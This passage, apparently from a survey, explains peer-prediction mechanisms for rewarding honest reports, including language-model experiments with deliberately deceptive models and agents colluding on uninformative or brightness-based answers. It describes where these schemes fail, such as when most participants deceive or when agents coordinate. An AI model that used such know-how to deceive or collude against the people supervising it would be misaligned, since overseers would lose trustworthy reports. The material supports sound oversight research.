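The principal can make it as likely as it wants, short of certain, that looking and reporting honestly is each agent's best response to honest partners in every round. The amount paid beyond the cost of looking grows roughly with the number of agents times the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks require about ten times as much in extra payments. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a similar guarantee of honesty can do much better.

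In 1,000 simulations, each with three agents labelling a million pictures, honesty was always the best strategy. But the first step used about 100,000 true labels, each costing ten times as much as an agent's look at a picture. The theory also assumes that agents have stable accuracy and care only about their current payment. An agent that planned ahead might gain by distorting the estimates.

### Peer prediction with language models

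A language model can write its answer in countless ways, so nobody can tabulate how often two answers occur together. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another language model, the *expert*, to estimate the probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob are two models that have answered the same question. The expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer, first without seeing Alice's and then after seeing it. Alice's score is

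log(probability with Alice's answer) − log(probability without it).

She scores 1.1 if her answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, and −0.7 if it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%. Every participant takes both roles in turn.

The method assumes that an agent that knows more can predict one that knows less, but not the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in a talk by asking how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, while people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4.

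Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. If their beliefs differ, honest reporting is still close to an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same population.

They tested the method on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. In the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and did not have the correct answers. Training on grades from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.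 The set of answers was fixed in advance, so the model had little chance to find new ways of raising its score.

In other experiments, with participants of up to 405 billion parameters, larger models generally got higher peer scores. To test for deception, Qiu and colleagues told some participants to give false but convincing answers. Peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert, and still worked when they were over 100 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Alice's honesty matters more to a weak expert because it has to rely on what she wrote, whereas a strong one can work out the answer alone. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

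The advantage of a weak expert varied. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a model beat the deceptive one on 54% of questions when both were the same size as the expert, and on 72–80% when they had 3 to 7 billion parameters. But with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won on only 44% of questions.

A strong expert could make peer scores misleading. In a test with participants of up to 8 billion parameters, peer scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness. Direct grades from a judge of that size had a correlation of 0.24, so a principal that has a good judge should let it grade the answers. The correlation between average peer score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

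### When empty agreement pays

If both agents in the picture example label everything "cat", they always agree and earn 1 each without looking at the pictures, compared with 0.54 for honest work. Neither gains by changing its report alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues' example also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which one agent always reports low and the other always reports high. Neither can improve its score by changing its report, and the principal gets the wrong actions half the time.

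*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a remedy from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) that compares reports on several tasks. An agent earns 1 if it agrees with its partner on a shared picture, but loses 1 if its label for a second picture matches the partner's label for a third. Agents that always say "cat" now earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest agents' labels match 82% of the time on a shared picture but only 50% of the time on different pictures, so they earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average before the cost of looking.

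This can fail when there are more than two possible answers. In peer grading, for example, one student giving a 4 may make it more likely that another gives a 5. Shnayder and colleagues therefore count any two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. No combination of strategies then earns more than honest reporting, and reporting without looking at the task earns strictly less. With enough tasks, the principal can learn from the reports which answers tend to occur together.

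*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a mechanism that keeps this advantage over uninformative reports and makes honesty a dominant strategy, assuming each agent uses the same strategy for every task. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies this kind of score to language models that evaluate another model's answers.

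Comparing several tasks doesn't help if agents can coordinate on something that varies from picture to picture. Suppose they label dark pictures "tiger" and bright ones "cat", and half the pictures are dark. They always agree on shared pictures and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is more than honest agents earn, and checking the brightness takes almost no effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that if a rule uses only agents' reports and doesn't depend on knowing how their observations are distributed, it can't always make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium. Such a rule can't distinguish labels based on the animal from labels based on the brightness.

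Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of reports against a trusted source and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose an agent earns 1 when a check confirms its label. Looking at the item costs the agent 0.1 and raises its chance of being right from 50% to 90%, so checking a quarter of the labels is enough to cover that cost. If the reward is 10, the principal needs to check only 2.5%. Honesty is then the agent's best choice whatever other agents do.

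Gao and colleagues found that adding peer prediction to spot checks did not reduce the number of checks needed under any of the general rules they examined. Spot checks alone only have to motivate each agent individually, whereas a rule that also pays for agreement has to draw the whole group away from a profitable shortcut. Some experiments with people found honest reporting under peer prediction, but in another, participants colluded on uninformative answers.

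### Mistakes that models share

Language models can agree on a wrong answer without intending to deceive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a group of models provides when judging which of two answers is better. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much as

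n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges based on five small open models, ρ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

Peer prediction rewards agents for reporting what they believe, so it can't correct a belief that they all share. Shared mistakes can also give a better-informed agent a reason to lie. If the principal pays simply for agreement, an agent that knows the answer to the rolling-circle puzzle earns more by giving the common wrong answer, 3. Under Qiu and colleagues' score, the correct answer could still help to predict that mistake, but only if the expert recognises that the puzzle invites it.

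A more varied group helps somewhat. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, but large models shared few errors with small ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. Qiu and colleagues checked whether their scores simply favoured answers resembling the majority's. The advantage of weak experts remained when participants came from different model families and when honest and deceptive participants were equally common.

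### Collusion and private knowledge

Agents can also agree to lie. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) points out that no payment rule based on reports can prevent this if all the agents can collude and pay one another. A payment rule can resist collusion only if some agents don't take part or the colluders can't coordinate fully.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover the case where one agent lies and the others are honest. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

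Peer prediction also gives an agent no reason to reveal something that only it knows. If one agent has found a hidden flaw and nothing the others know is related to it, reporting the flaw won't help predict their answers. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group, which could include people. An agent could then never be sure that it is the only one that knows, and colluders would find it harder to coordinate. They describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution to either problem.
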